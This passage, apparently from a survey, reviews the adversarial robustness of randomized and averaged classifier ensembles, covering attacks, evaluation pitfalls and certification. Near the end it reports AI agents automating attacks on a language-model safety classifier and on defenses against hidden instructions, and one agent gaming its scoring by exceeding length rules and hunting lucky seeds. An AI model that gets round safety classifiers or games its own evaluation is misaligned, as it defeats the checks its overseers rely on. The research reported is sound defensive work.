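| Fool both at once | p₂ | 1 |
| Fool only member 1 | p₃ | α₁ |
| Fool only member 2 | p₄ | α₂ |
| Fool neither | p₅ | 0 |

The members' individual adversarial risks are η₁ = p₁ + p₂ + p₃ and η₂ = p₁ + p₂ + p₄. Multiplying each share by its expected error and adding the results gives the ensemble's risk. As α₁ goes from 0 to 1, this risk follows a straight line with at most one bend, at ½. Its minimum must therefore be at 0, ½ or 1, and the theorem follows:

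- If p₁ > |η₁ − η₂|, picking each member half the time is the only best choice, and the risk is (η₁ + η₂ − p₁)/2.
- Otherwise, no mixture beats always using the better member.

Suppose the two members' risks are 0.50 and 0.55, and on 10% of inputs the attacker can fool either member but not both at once. The difference in risk is 0.05, which is less than 0.10, so the condition holds. The ensemble's risk is (0.50 + 0.55 − 0.10)/2 = 0.475, slightly lower than the first member's 0.50. If the attacker were limited in this way on only 4% of inputs, the ensemble's risk would be 0.505, and the defender should use the first member alone.

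The theorem holds for any kind of classifier and any closed and bounded set of perturbations. For linear members, p₁ counts the inputs where the budget is large enough to fool each member separately but too small to fool both at once. At a larger budget, such an input can move into the second row of the table, where randomizing doesn't help.

BAT's evaluators tried many weightings and found that choosing the first member about 90% of the time worked best. By the theorem, an uneven mixture of two members can never be the only best choice, so this result suggested that the attack was faulty. BAT's ResNet-20 members are also very unequal, with risks of 0.54 and 1. For mixing them to help, the attacker would have to be able to fool either member, but not both at once, on more than 46% of images.

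With three members, the defender needs to check only ten weightings: each member alone, each pair in equal shares, all three equally, and half on one member with a quarter on each of the others.

For M members with risks sorted from lowest to highest, η₁ ≤ … ≤ η_M, Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that

min over k of (η_k / k) ≤ ensemble's risk ≤ η_M

The lower bound is easiest to see when all M risks equal η. At least one member answers with probability 1/M or more, and an attacker who always aims at that member causes an expected error of at least η/M. Dividing risks of 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60 by 1, 2 and 3 gives 0.50, 0.275 and 0.20, so no weighting can bring the ensemble's risk below 0.20. The ensemble could reach that limit only if the attacker could fool just one member at a time. If the second member's risk is more than twice the first's, mixing the two can't help.

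If every member but the first has a risk of 1, an ensemble needs at least 1/η₁ members to beat the first. Dbouk and Shanbhag write that BAT violates this requirement, but with η₁ at 0.58, two members are enough to meet it. The bound still limits their accuracy to 50%, below the 55% that Pinot and colleagues had reported.

The upper bound means that a randomized ensemble is never worse than its worst member, but an averaged ensemble can be. Suppose the attacker can fool each of three members on a different third of the inputs, and a fooled member is confident enough to change the average. Each member has a risk of ⅓, and so does a random choice among them, but the average is wrong on every input.

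### BARRE

These results suggest that the members should have similar risks and that an attacker shouldn't be able to fool them together. BARRE, the method Dbouk and Shanbhag built on these results, starts with one adversarially trained network. Each new member starts as a copy of the previous one and trains on adversarial examples made against the whole mixture, including itself. This training gives the new member some robustness of its own, which BAT's second member lacked.

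At regular intervals during training, the method attacks the current mixture on the training images, records each member's error rate and lowers the probability of choosing members that fail more often. With a perfect attack, this procedure converges to the best weighting. In practice, a weak attack can make a weak member look useful.

The next table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ARC with an L∞ budget of 8/255. The independent members are adversarially trained networks that differ only in their random starting weights.

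| Network | One member | Random choice among independent members | BARRE | Ensemble size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 42.0% | 45.8% | 47.4% | 5 |
| MobileNetV1 | 46.2% | 49.6% | 49.9% | 5 |
| ResNet-18 | 48.7% | 51.4% | 52.1% | 4 |

Most of the improvement came from having several adversarially trained members rather than from BARRE's special training, which added 0.3 to 1.6 points. On CIFAR-100, BARRE scored 2.8 to 4.1 points higher than a single member.

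Members trained for averaging were less suitable for random selection, because a member that helps the average can still be weak when it answers alone. Dbouk and Shanbhag drew at random among five MobileNetV1 networks trained with the margin-boosting method, and the best weighting on CIFAR-10 gave the fifth network zero probability.

The strongest argument for BARRE is that it needs little computation. With four ResNet-18 networks, BARRE reached 52.1% and the averaged margin-boosting ensemble reached 52.2%, but BARRE used a quarter of the computation per image. Five small MobileNetV1 networks trained with BARRE were also more robust than one adversarially trained ResNet-18 (49.9% against 48.7%) and used less than a third of the computation, although the system still has to store all five networks.

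The results are far from the theoretical limit. If all five ResNet-20 members were as robust as the first, the lower bound would allow an accuracy of up to 88%. The two-member theorem helps explain the gap. Adding a second ResNet-20 raised accuracy by 2.4 points, from 42.0% to 44.4%. If the system picked each member half the time, p₁ was only 4.8 points larger than the difference between the members' risks. Unless that difference was large, only a small share of images allowed the attacker to fool either member but not both at once. These accuracies are upper bounds because the evaluation relied on ARC, which can miss perturbations that fool several members together.

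### Random choice compared with a fixed rule

Beating its own best member doesn't make a randomized ensemble the best use of those members. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, extended the two-member condition to any mixture:

risk of the mixture = average risk of its members − average "matching penny gap"

The gap at an input is the total probability of the members that the attacker can fool individually, minus the largest total probability of members that a single perturbation can fool. For two equally likely members, the gap is ½ on inputs where the attacker can fool either member but not both with the same perturbation, which gives the same formula as before. The mixture has lower risk than its best member exactly when the average gap exceeds the difference between the members' average risk and the lowest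 risk of any member.

They also proved that with two classes, some fixed classifier always does at least as well as the mixture. It answers B whenever the mixture's probability of answering B is above some threshold t. For a randomized ensemble, this classifier is a weighted vote.

Suppose the best perturbation of a class A input raises the mixture's probability of answering B to 0.3. The mixture's risk on that input is then 0.3, and the fixed classifier fails on it for every t below 0.3, which is 30% of all thresholds. The same reasoning applies to class B. The mixture's risk therefore equals the average risk over all thresholds, so at least one threshold has equal or lower risk.

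In the example of inputs on a line, the mixture had a risk of ¾. Thresholds below ½ give a classifier with a risk of 1, and all other thresholds give one that always answers A, with a risk of ½. This constant classifier beats the mixture, so the example shows only that randomizing can improve on the example's two members. A random draw can still be useful when computation is limited, because a weighted vote has to run every member.

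With more than two classes, randomizing can beat every fixed classifier. In *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) describe five equally likely inputs, each from a different class, arranged in a ring. The attacker can move any two neighbors to the same point. A fixed classifier gives that point only one label, so it can protect at most one input from each neighboring pair. That is at most two of the five inputs, so its risk is at least 3/5. A randomized classifier can give each of the two possible labels half the time at every shared point, which makes it right half the time on all five inputs and lowers the risk to 1/2.

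They proved that for finite sets of inputs, randomizing can help only if the overlaps contain at least one of three structures: a ring of more than three inputs, the complement of such a ring (where overlapping and non-overlapping pairs are swapped), or a group of inputs that overlap in pairs but not all at once. None of these structures guarantees a benefit.

The advantage of randomizing approaches ½ in some cases. Suppose that the attacker can move any two of n inputs to a common point, but never three, and that every input has a different class. A fixed classifier can protect only one input, while a randomized one can be right half the time on each, so the risks differ by ½ − 1/n. These results compare the best possible classifiers, not networks that anyone knows how to train. If inputs from different classes are always more than twice the attack budget apart, a perfectly robust fixed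 classifier exists, so randomizing doesn't help.

### Attackers who can try again

All these risks assume that each input gets one answer. An attacker who can resubmit an input may need the system to err only once, for example to get a file past a malware filter. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call this the "Nag Factor" in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*. If a randomized system answers an input correctly with probability p, independently each time, it answers correctly N times in a row with probability pᴺ.

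If the attacker's image fools one of two equally likely members, the system has a 3% chance of getting through five attempts without a mistake. If it fools one of five, the chance is 11% for ten attempts and about 1% for twenty. Choosing the weak member less often only delays the failure. A member that answers 10% of the time and always fails on the image will more likely than not cause an error within seven attempts.

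With unlimited attempts, the attacker succeeds on every input where any member is vulnerable. In the earlier two-member example, randomizing reduced the risk from 0.50 to 0.475 for a single query. With unlimited retries, the risk is at least 0.55, the risk of the worse member, so using the first member alone would be safer. All three DVERGE networks failed completely against attacks built for them, so a persistent attacker would eventually succeed on every image. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues explicitly leave retries out of their analysis because they study the average error rate, which is the right measure if the attacker gets one attempt per input or if each error does a similar amount of harm.

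Retries also help an attacker who doesn't know the members. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) simulated an attacker who submits the same probe several times and discards any that get inconsistent answers. The attack's success measure was 16.7% higher than when the attacker ignored the randomness.

Lucas and colleagues recommend avoiding randomness where possible. They tested randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. With fresh noise for every query, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell as the attacker resubmitted the same images, even with 100 copies per vote. Resubmitting had no effect when every query used the same noise. The fixed and random versions were about equally robust against PGD once each vote used five or more copies.

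Lucas and colleagues also tested a defense that adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model. Its robust accuracy was 88% with fresh noise and 67% with one fixed noise pattern. They conclude that most of the robustness comes from the denoising step. Cycling through three fixed patterns in order also gave 88%. That sequence is completely predictable, so some of the apparent benefit of randomness may come from an attack that didn't account for the changing noise.

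*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proves that a classifier that adds random noise can use a limited number of noise draws chosen in advance and keep nearly the same adversarial loss. The number of draws needed grows only logarithmically with the number of options the attacker has.

A defender using a randomized ensemble could draw one member and keep using it, so that an attacker gains nothing by resubmitting an image that doesn't fool that member. But this protection lasts only until the attacker tries a second image built against a different member.

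## How can one tell a robust ensemble from a weak attack?

High accuracy under attack can mean that an ensemble has few adversarial examples or that the attack failed to find them. In 2024 and 2025, researchers disagreed about which was true of a new ensemble. The designers overestimated its accuracy under attack because they used too weak an attack, and the critics at first underestimated it because a bug let their attack exceed its budget.

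### An ensemble inside one network

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) describes an image classifier whose ensemble members all belong to one network. The system makes copies of a 32-pixel-wide image at widths of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels, enlarges the smaller ones to full size and stacks all four, so the network receives 12 color channels instead of three. Each copy also gets random noise, a shift of up to three pixels, and small changes in contrast and color. The noise strength is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, about three times the usual L∞ budget of 8/255. The constant, tiny involuntary movements of the human eye inspired the design.

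The ensemble's members are simple classifiers that read the network's intermediate layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan noticed that when an attack made the network mistake a dog for a car, the intermediate layers still mostly indicated a dog. But that attack targeted only the network's final output, so an attack that targets all the layers together might still fool them.

A new combining rule, CrossMax, merges the members' answers:

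1. From each member's logits, subtract that member's highest logit, so that its favorite class scores 0.
2. From each class's scores, subtract the highest score that any member now gives that class.
3. Give each class its k-th highest remaining score, and return the class with the best result.

The released code uses k = 3. For ensembles of separate networks, CrossMax takes the median instead. The idea comes from the Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Under CrossMax, one overconfident member alone can't determine the outcome, as it can when the system averages logits.

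In this example, an attacker has fooled only the fifth of five members. Each cell lists the scores for cat, dog and truck.

| Member | Logits | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 2, 0 | 0, −2, −4 | 0, −2, −1 |
| 2 | 5, 2, 1 | 0, −3, −4 | 0, −3, −1 |
| 3 | 3, 1, 0 | 0, −2, −3 | 0, −2, 0 |
| 4 | 4, 3, 0 | 0, −1, −4 | 0, −1, −1 |
| 5 (fooled) | 0, 20, 0 | −20, 0, −20 | −20, 0, −17 |
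| Combined | Mean: 3.2, 5.6, 0.2 | | Third-highest: 0, −2, −1 |

Averaging returns "dog" because of one member. CrossMax returns "cat".

A class's final score is its third-highest score after step 1 minus its highest, so CrossMax picks the class with the smallest gap between the two. Oddly, this puts "truck" ahead of "dog", although no member ranks "truck" first.

This also makes the rule a poor guide for gradient descent. If no member prefers "dog" yet, lowering the score for "dog" in the member that comes closest to preferring it can raise the result for "dog", which is the opposite of what the attacker needs. As long as three members rank the true class first, the result for the true class is exactly 0, and a small change to the image doesn't affect it.

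Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, with an L∞ budget of 8/255 and no adversarial training. The CIFAR-100 figure was five points above the best earlier defense. With light adversarial training, the figures rose to 78% and 51%.

They also had visual evidence, because images they changed to make the network predict a particular class often looked like that class to a person. They proposed an "Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis", according to which a model whose adversarial examples look meaningful to people will also be robust.

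### Signs that the attack was too weak

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defense with its designers' released code. Under AutoAttack, their version kept 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 figure is lower than the published one because the designers had not released their larger models.

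Before building a new attack, the researchers looked for signs of gradient masking. They plotted the loss over a two-dimensional slice of the input space around an image, with one axis pointing toward a known adversarial example and the other in a random perpendicular direction. The surface had many sharp spikes where an attacker following the gradient would get stuck. Fixing the random choices made the surface much smoother but left a pronounced local minimum. Averaging the loss over many random draws instead revealed a stable overall slope with small spikes.

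They also ran the original attack on a model with planted adversarial examples, a test from *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022). The evaluator keeps the defended network but replaces its final layer with a new two-class layer, trained so that every test image has an adversarial example within the budget. If the attack fails on an image, it has missed an example known to exist. The evaluator must also ensure that random guessing can't easily find the planted examples, or the test would be too easy.

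The original attack succeeded on only 60% of the images. This rate doesn't measure the defense's true accuracy, because planted examples may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. For the same reason, an attack that passes the test could still miss natural examples.

The test has a good record, though. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* applied it to thirteen published defenses and found that the original attacks on eleven of them were too weak. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defenses, and stronger attacks then broke the other two. The thirteen defenses included three detectors. For a defense that combined several outputs, the test planted examples in an ensemble of two-class layers.

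### From 62% to 11%

Zhang and colleagues then improved the attack in stages. The table shows robust accuracy on 100 images from each dataset, averaged over ten runs because the defense is randomized.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy that averages, then transferred | 32.6% | 22.2% |
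| The same, with gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps, more draws and a margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Better of this attack and a second one | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The most informative step was to replace CrossMax with a simple average in a copy of the defense. Attacks on the copy reliably reduced its accuracy. This result alone could mean either that CrossMax provided real robustness that the copy lacked or that it only hid the gradient. To find out which, Zhang and colleagues tested the real defense on the images that had fooled the copy. Its accuracy was more than a third lower than when it was attacked directly, so CrossMax had been masking the gradient.

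Unlike the stand-ins that Athalye and colleagues tested, this copy worked well even though it replaced the masking component in the forward pass too. An attacker may have to try replacing the component in the backward pass only and in both passes.

Transfer from the copy accounts for 21 of the 51 points lost on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, it accounts for 12 of 34, slightly less than the switch from AutoAttack to a long run of PGD. These shares depend on the order in which the researchers made the changes. Averaging over random draws, for example, might have accounted for a larger share if it had come first.

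Schlarmann, Croce and Hein were evaluating the defense at the same time, and the paper also includes their attack. It uses APGD, AutoAttack's version of PGD. For the first 30% of the steps it searches within three times the allowed budget, for the next 30% within twice the budget, and for the rest within the budget itself, so the final image meets the limit. The larger initial range helps the attack find a promising direction. This attack left accuracies of 13.8% and 15.9%.

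Two separately designed attacks gave closely matching results, so a major error in either is less likely. But both used the copy that averages, so they could still have missed the same adversarial examples.

### A bug in the attack

These figures come from a corrected version of the paper. The first version, from November 2024, reported accuracy close to zero. Fort tried to reproduce that result with his own code, which tracked the size of each perturbation, and got inconsistent results. He then examined the original code. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, explains what was wrong.

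The attack ran PGD in up to 20 rounds. Within each round, the code correctly kept the image within 8/255 of that round's starting point. But each new round started from the previous round's altered image and measured the budget from there. The total change after the first four rounds was about 8/255, 15.8/255, 23.6/255 and 30.5/255, and after 20 rounds it could reach 160/255. A budget of 128/255 is enough to turn every image the same gray, so near-zero accuracy at that size is not evidence that a defense is weak.

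Jie Zhang confirmed the error on December 10, 2024, and Florian Tramèr acknowledged it publicly two days later. The corrected paper has a new attack, a new title, and a note thanking Fort for finding the bug.

Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robustness only if every successful attack stays within the perturbation budget. A perturbation that exceeds the budget can make a defense look weaker than it is. The corrected evaluation still supports the critics' main claim that the original figures were far too high, but not their initial claim that almost no robustness remained.

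### What remained in dispute

Fort concluded that the defense keeps "non-trivial" robustness. He attacked a stronger version, with members on all 54 layers of its network, and kept the changes to each image within 8/255. His preliminary robustness figure for CIFAR-100 was above 20%, compared with Zhang and colleagues' 13.6%.

The two results are compatible. The networks were different, and the 13.6% was measured on only 100 images, so sampling error alone could put the true value anywhere from about 8% to 22%. Fort's note doesn't give his attack settings, so it is hard to judge how much further a stronger attack would have reduced the 20%. Both figures are less than half of the original 48% and well below the roughly 43% that the best earlier defense had achieved.

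Fort's second argument concerns what should count as a successful attack. In November 2024 he showed a lecture audience two altered images that the ensemble had misclassified, a house as a road and a sea as a mountain. Given a short list of classes, most of the audience made the same mistakes. Fort argues that such a perturbation may have changed what the image shows, so the model's answer is not clearly an error.

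One objection to fixed budgets is that they can allow changes that alter what a person sees in an image. This is reasonable, but two images and a short list of answers are little evidence for it. Zhang and colleagues examined their own adversarial examples and found that some changes were meaningful to a person, such as a cat that had become more like a dog, while others were not. To restore the original 47.9% on CIFAR-100, about two-thirds of their successful attacks would have to be of the meaningful kind. A proper test would show people a random sample of successful attacks mixed with unaltered images.

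They also reject interpretable gradients as evidence of robustness. Many robust models have gradients that look meaningful to people, but a model can have such gradients without being robust. ME-Net, an earlier defense, had interpretable gradients but only modest robustness.

### Checks for an evaluator

This dispute and the earlier failed evaluations suggest several checks. Each can expose a faulty evaluation, but none can prove that an ensemble is robust.

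| Check | Result if the evaluation is sound | What another result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Give the attack more steps | Accuracy levels off | The attack stopped too early |
| Restart from other points and keep the highest loss | Accuracy stays level or falls | If accuracy rises, the loss doesn't match the defense |
| Plant adversarial examples | The attack finds nearly all of them | The attack is too weak |
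| Attack a simplified copy and transfer the images | They do no better than a direct attack | The missing component masks the gradient |
| Use a different kind of attack, such as one without gradients | It breaks few additional images | The main attack has a blind spot |
| Increase the budget until every image can turn gray | Accuracy falls to the level of guessing | The attack misses examples that must exist |
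| Check the saved images with a separate script | Every image is within the budget | The attack code has a bug |

Two earlier cases show why the first two checks matter. The original attack on ADP took too few steps, and extra restarts raised the measured accuracy of the randomized ensemble BAT.

If the defense is randomized, the evaluator also has to decide how many random draws to average in each gradient. In a test on 32 images, Zhang and colleagues found that the defense's accuracy kept falling as they added draws, up to about 100 per step. Beyond that, more draws did not consistently lower it. They also attacked images that the defense had misclassified without any attack, since it might classify those correctly on the next draw.

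Randomness can also distort the count of successes. If the evaluator tests an image many times and counts the attack as successful after one wrong answer, the result measures the success rate of an attacker who gets many attempts. To measure the risk from a single query, the evaluator should choose the final image first and then score it on fresh random draws.

The simplified copy can be crude. An evaluator might replace a majority vote with an average, or remove a step that processes the image before classification. Any transferred image that fools the full defense within the budget counts as a success. If the images fail, the copy may have been too different from the full defense.

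The budget check works best when it shares no code with the attack. For their corrected PGD attack, Zhang and colleagues saved the final images to disk, and a second script loaded the original images and the original defense and only scored the results. This script would have caught the earlier bug, because it would have compared each altered image with the original photograph rather than the previous round's output. It also allows an attack to exceed the budget temporarily, as the APGD attack did, because the script checks only the final image.

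AutoAttack does not make these checks unnecessary. It fooled the CIFAR-100 ensemble only 52% of the time, compared with 86% for the adaptive attacks.

### Can software build the attack?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. By their count, the share of new defenses tested with such attacks had risen from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, but many designers had reused an attack written for an earlier defense without adapting it to their own. Yet Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break the thirteen defenses, and Zhang and colleagues found the same in 2024. If the techniques already exist, software might be able to choose among them.

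One approach is to build a better standard set of attacks. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) use attacks that search for the smallest perturbation that fools a model on each image, as the Carlini-Wagner attack does. From the sizes of these perturbations, they can plot robust accuracy for every perturbation budget instead of reporting it for a single ε.

They wanted to find a combination of attacks that nearly matches the best result in a large pool with much less computation. Their algorithm starts with no attacks and repeatedly adds or extends whichever one improves the result most per query, where a query is one forward or backward pass through the network. They chose the combinations using 17 models and tested them on 13 others. With 12,000 queries per image, the results over the whole range of budgets were at least as good as AutoAttack's on all 13 models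 for the L1 norm, 12 for L2 and 10 for L∞. At the standard L∞ budgets, AutoAttack was still slightly stronger, by an average of 0.2 points.

The full curves showed that rankings can depend heavily on the perturbation budget. For L2 attacks on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 defenses moved at least five places as the budget changed. An evaluator who compares two ensembles at one value of ε may therefore rank them differently at another.

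This approach can't distinguish a robust ensemble from one with masked gradients. Scionis and colleagues measure how close a combination comes to the best attack in their pool, and if every attack in the pool fails for the same reason, the combination still scores close to 100%. They acknowledge that the pool contains only gradient-based attacks, so it doesn't fairly test defenses that obscure their gradients, as CrossMax does.

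### Agents that write attacks

Unlike a fixed set of attacks, an AI agent can read a defense's code and write a new attack for it. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this ability in *AutoAdvExBench*. They searched more than 600,000 papers for defenses with public code and, after a few hours of work on each candidate, could reproduce the defenses in 46 papers, which gave 51 implementations. They added 24 simplified defenses from a course for students. The agent receives the code and 1,000 images, and has to alter the images by no more than a stated amount. It succeeds if the defense's accuracy falls below half of its accuracy on unaltered images.

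Their agent has four steps: run the defense, make it differentiable, take one gradient step, and extend that step into a full PGD attack. The best model in the first version of the paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed these steps on 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the 51 research defenses, respectively. The hardest part was getting a useful gradient. In one case, the agent replaced an operation that had no gradient with an invented one that summed the pixels. When the gradient existed but pointed the wrong way, the agent never found a correct fix. Outdated software was also an obstacle, and no model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an early version of TensorFlow.

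The final version of the paper, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), includes newer models:

| Agent | Research defenses broken | Student exercises broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| All agents combined | 37% | 87% |

These results date from mid-2025, and current models would probably do better. Even so, the results weaken the claim that nobody can automate an adaptive attack. But an agent's failure is poor evidence that a defense is robust, because the agents did worst when gradients were misleading, which is also when human evaluators most often go wrong. The threshold for success is also easy to meet. On the CIFAR-10 ensemble, an agent would have succeeded with any attack that brought accuracy below 44.5%, which is 20 points above the best known result. Transferring PGD from the copy that averages would have been enough.

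Newer projects have agents improve the attack algorithm itself. In *Claudini* (2026), agents received 33 published attacks on language models and repeatedly wrote, tested and revised new versions. Their best attack on an OpenAI safety classifier succeeded on 80% of held-out harmful requests, compared with 48% for the best existing method. Their attacks succeeded every time against a model trained to ignore instructions hidden in the text it processes, compared with 82% for the best tuned existing attack. The agents had developed those attacks on other models and for an unrelated task.

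Most of the progress came from combining published methods and adjusting their settings. *Claudini* argues that every new defense should have to withstand at least this kind of automated search. But the researchers gave the agents the loss function to minimize, and choosing that function is often the main difficulty of attacking an ensemble. The experiment therefore automated only part of the work that Tramèr and colleagues had in mind.

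*AutoDojo* (2026) applies automated adaptive attacks to five defenses that protect AI agents from hidden instructions. All five had kept the success rate of a fixed set of attacks close to its minimum. The adaptive attacks raised the success rate again for every defense except Progent.

Automated attackers need the same checks as human ones. In one *Claudini* run, the agent ran out of real improvements after about 95 versions and began to exploit the scoring. It made its attack strings longer than the rules allowed, searched for lucky random seeds and started each run from the best earlier result. Its score on the training task improved a lot, but the changes didn't help on held-out requests.

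## Can an ensemble be proved safe against every attacker?

An ensemble can be proved safe on some inputs, but only against a stated kind of change. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a given budget changes a system's answer on a particular input. Testing with attacks can't provide this guarantee, because an attack tries only some of the possible perturbations and may miss one that works.

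Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a system both classifies correctly and certifies. It is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound. If an ensemble keeps 60% accuracy under attack and has 40% certified accuracy, its true robust accuracy is between 40% and 60%. The lower bound holds only if the certificates are sound, meaning that no allowed perturbation can change the system's answer on a certified input.

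### Building on the members' own certificates

The simplest approach certifies each member separately. Jonas and Evans point out that if one member of a unanimity ensemble provably keeps the right answer, no allowed perturbation can make all the members wrong. Under majority voting, more than half of the members need certificates. Both tests fail to certify safe ensembles in which every member has a weakness but no single perturbation exploits enough of them. On MNIST, the approach worked fairly well for unanimity but was almost useless for majority votes in large ensembles.

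Some ways of combining certificates are unsound. A cascade tries its members in a fixed order, returns the answer of the first one that can certify its prediction, and treats that member's certificate as its own. Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*, showed that the cascade's certificate can be wrong even if every member's certificate is valid. Suppose the first member can't certify its answer for an image of a cat, but the second certifies "cat". On a slightly altered copy, the first member may certify "dog", and the cascade then returns "dog" even though the second member still answers "cat".

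Their attack searches for such copies. On MNIST with an L∞ budget of 0.1, one published cascade had a claimed certified accuracy of 96.3%, but the attack reduced its accuracy to 11.2%. Its best member had a valid certified accuracy of 95.5%. On CIFAR-10 the damage was much smaller. Mangal and colleagues write that the cascades were almost always less robust than their best member, but their results show this in only 7 of 15 tests. In the other 8, the attack was too weak to determine whether the cascade was less robust.

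They also proved that a cautious form of weighted voting is sound. It assumes that an attacker can move every uncertified vote to the runner-up. The ensemble's prediction is certified if the winner's certified votes outnumber the runner-up's certified votes plus all the uncertified ones. Suppose three members are each correct and certified on 50 of 100 images, and 75 of the images each have two members that are correct and certified. The vote is then certified on 75 images, compared with 50 for each member alone. Gains like this were hard to achieve on real datasets, because the members' certified inputs have to differ but still overlap enough to form majorities.

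### Exact verification

A more thorough method analyzes all the members together. *Robustness Verification for Classifier Ensembles* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2020) does this for the randomizing attacker in Perdomo and Singer's game. Each attack now assigns one perturbation to every image in a set X, and a randomized attack chooses among several of these at random. Its value is the lowest average expected error that any classifier in the set C achieves against it. An ensemble is robust for a budget ε and a threshold α if every randomized attack within the budget has a value below α.

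The attacker needs only a finite number of attacks, even though there are infinitely many possible perturbations. Each attack causes every classifier to make between 0 and |X| errors. If two attacks produce the same error count on each classifier, the attacker can drop one and give its probability to the other. This leaves at most (|X| + 1)^|C| attacks, or 125 for three classifiers and four images. By a standard result in linear programming, an optimal mixture never needs more attacks than there are classifiers, so three are enough in this case.

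Gross and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether an attack of a given value exists. They started from the known NP-hard problem of deciding whether some input in a given range makes a neural network's outputs fall in a given range. For each condition ℓ ≤ g(x) ≤ u, they constructed two classifiers. One errs exactly when g(x) ≥ ℓ and the other exactly when g(x) ≤ u, so a perturbation fools both only if it meets the condition. Finding one perturbation that fools all the classifiers would solve the original problem.

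To decide actual cases, they wrote the networks, perturbations and probabilities as constraints and gave them to two kinds of solver. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver looks for values that satisfy a logical formula containing arithmetic. A mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) solver handles linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers, such as a 0-or-1 variable that can record whether a unit in the network is active. Any solution is a working attack, and a proof that no solution exists shows the ensemble is robust.

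The problems were tiny, with two or three classifiers, two classes, and two to four images ranging from 6×6 to 10×10 pixels. The SMT solver Z3 and the MILP solver Gurobi both attempted 14 of these problems with a two-hour limit. Z3 finished four and never proved an ensemble robust. Gurobi finished 13, ten of them in under a minute.

Most of these were easy cases. The budgets limited the L1 norm, the sum of all pixel changes. Gurobi found attacks at budgets of 50 to 1,000 and proved robustness only at budgets of 0.1 or less. One of the proofs, for three classifiers and a threshold of 0.9, covered only mixtures of two attacks, so it doesn't rule out a mixture of three.

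NP-hardness gives a defender little protection. It means no efficient algorithm can answer the question correctly for every ensemble, unless P equals NP. A particular trained ensemble may still be easy to attack. An attacker needs only one perturbation that works, and PGD often finds one, though it isn't guaranteed to. The hardness is a bigger problem for the defender, who has to rule out every perturbation. Certifying a single network of this type is already NP-complete, so the hardness doesn't come from combining members.

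### A certified radius from random noise

Randomized smoothing, which Lucas and colleagues tested, can certify much larger networks. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to copies of an image, labels each copy with a base classifier, and takes the majority vote. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) describes this as an ensemble created by randomizing the input.

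Suppose the base classifier gives the leading class with probability at least p_A and any other class with probability at most p_B. The smoothed answer then stays the same for every perturbation with an L2 length below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Moving the image a short distance moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. The old and new clouds overlap so much that the probabilities can change only by a limited amount, whatever the base classifier is.

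Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, describe the usual procedure. With σ = 0.5, it might go as follows:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies. The most common answer is "cat".
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies. The answer is "cat" for 84,500 of them.
3. Compute a lower limit for the true probability of "cat" that holds with 99.9% confidence. This gives p_A = 0.841.
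4. All other classes together have a probability of at most 0.159, so use that for p_B.
5. Φ⁻¹(0.841) is 1.00 and Φ⁻¹(0.159) is −1.00, so R = 0.25 × 2.00 = 0.50.

If the lower limit is 0.5 or less, the system gives no certificate. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer, the limit is only 0.99993, so the radius can't exceed about 3.8σ, or 1.9 here. More noise allows a larger radius but makes the images harder to classify.

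### Why averaging members can enlarge the radius

The base classifier can itself be an ensemble. Noise makes a member's lead for the top class, measured in logits, vary from copy to copy. Horváth and colleagues showed that averaging the logits of k similar members leaves the mean lead unchanged but multiplies its variance by

(1 + ζ(k − 1)) / k

where ζ is the correlation between members, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. As members are added, this factor approaches ζ.

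In the example above, suppose there are two classes and the lead follows a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The lead is positive 84.1% of the time, which gives a radius of 0.50, ignoring sampling error. Averaging ten such members with ζ = 0.5 reduces the standard deviation to 0.74, so the lead is positive 91.1% of the time and the radius rises to 0.67. Adding more members could not raise the radius above 0.71. If the mean lead were negative, averaging would make the ensemble give the wrong answer more often.

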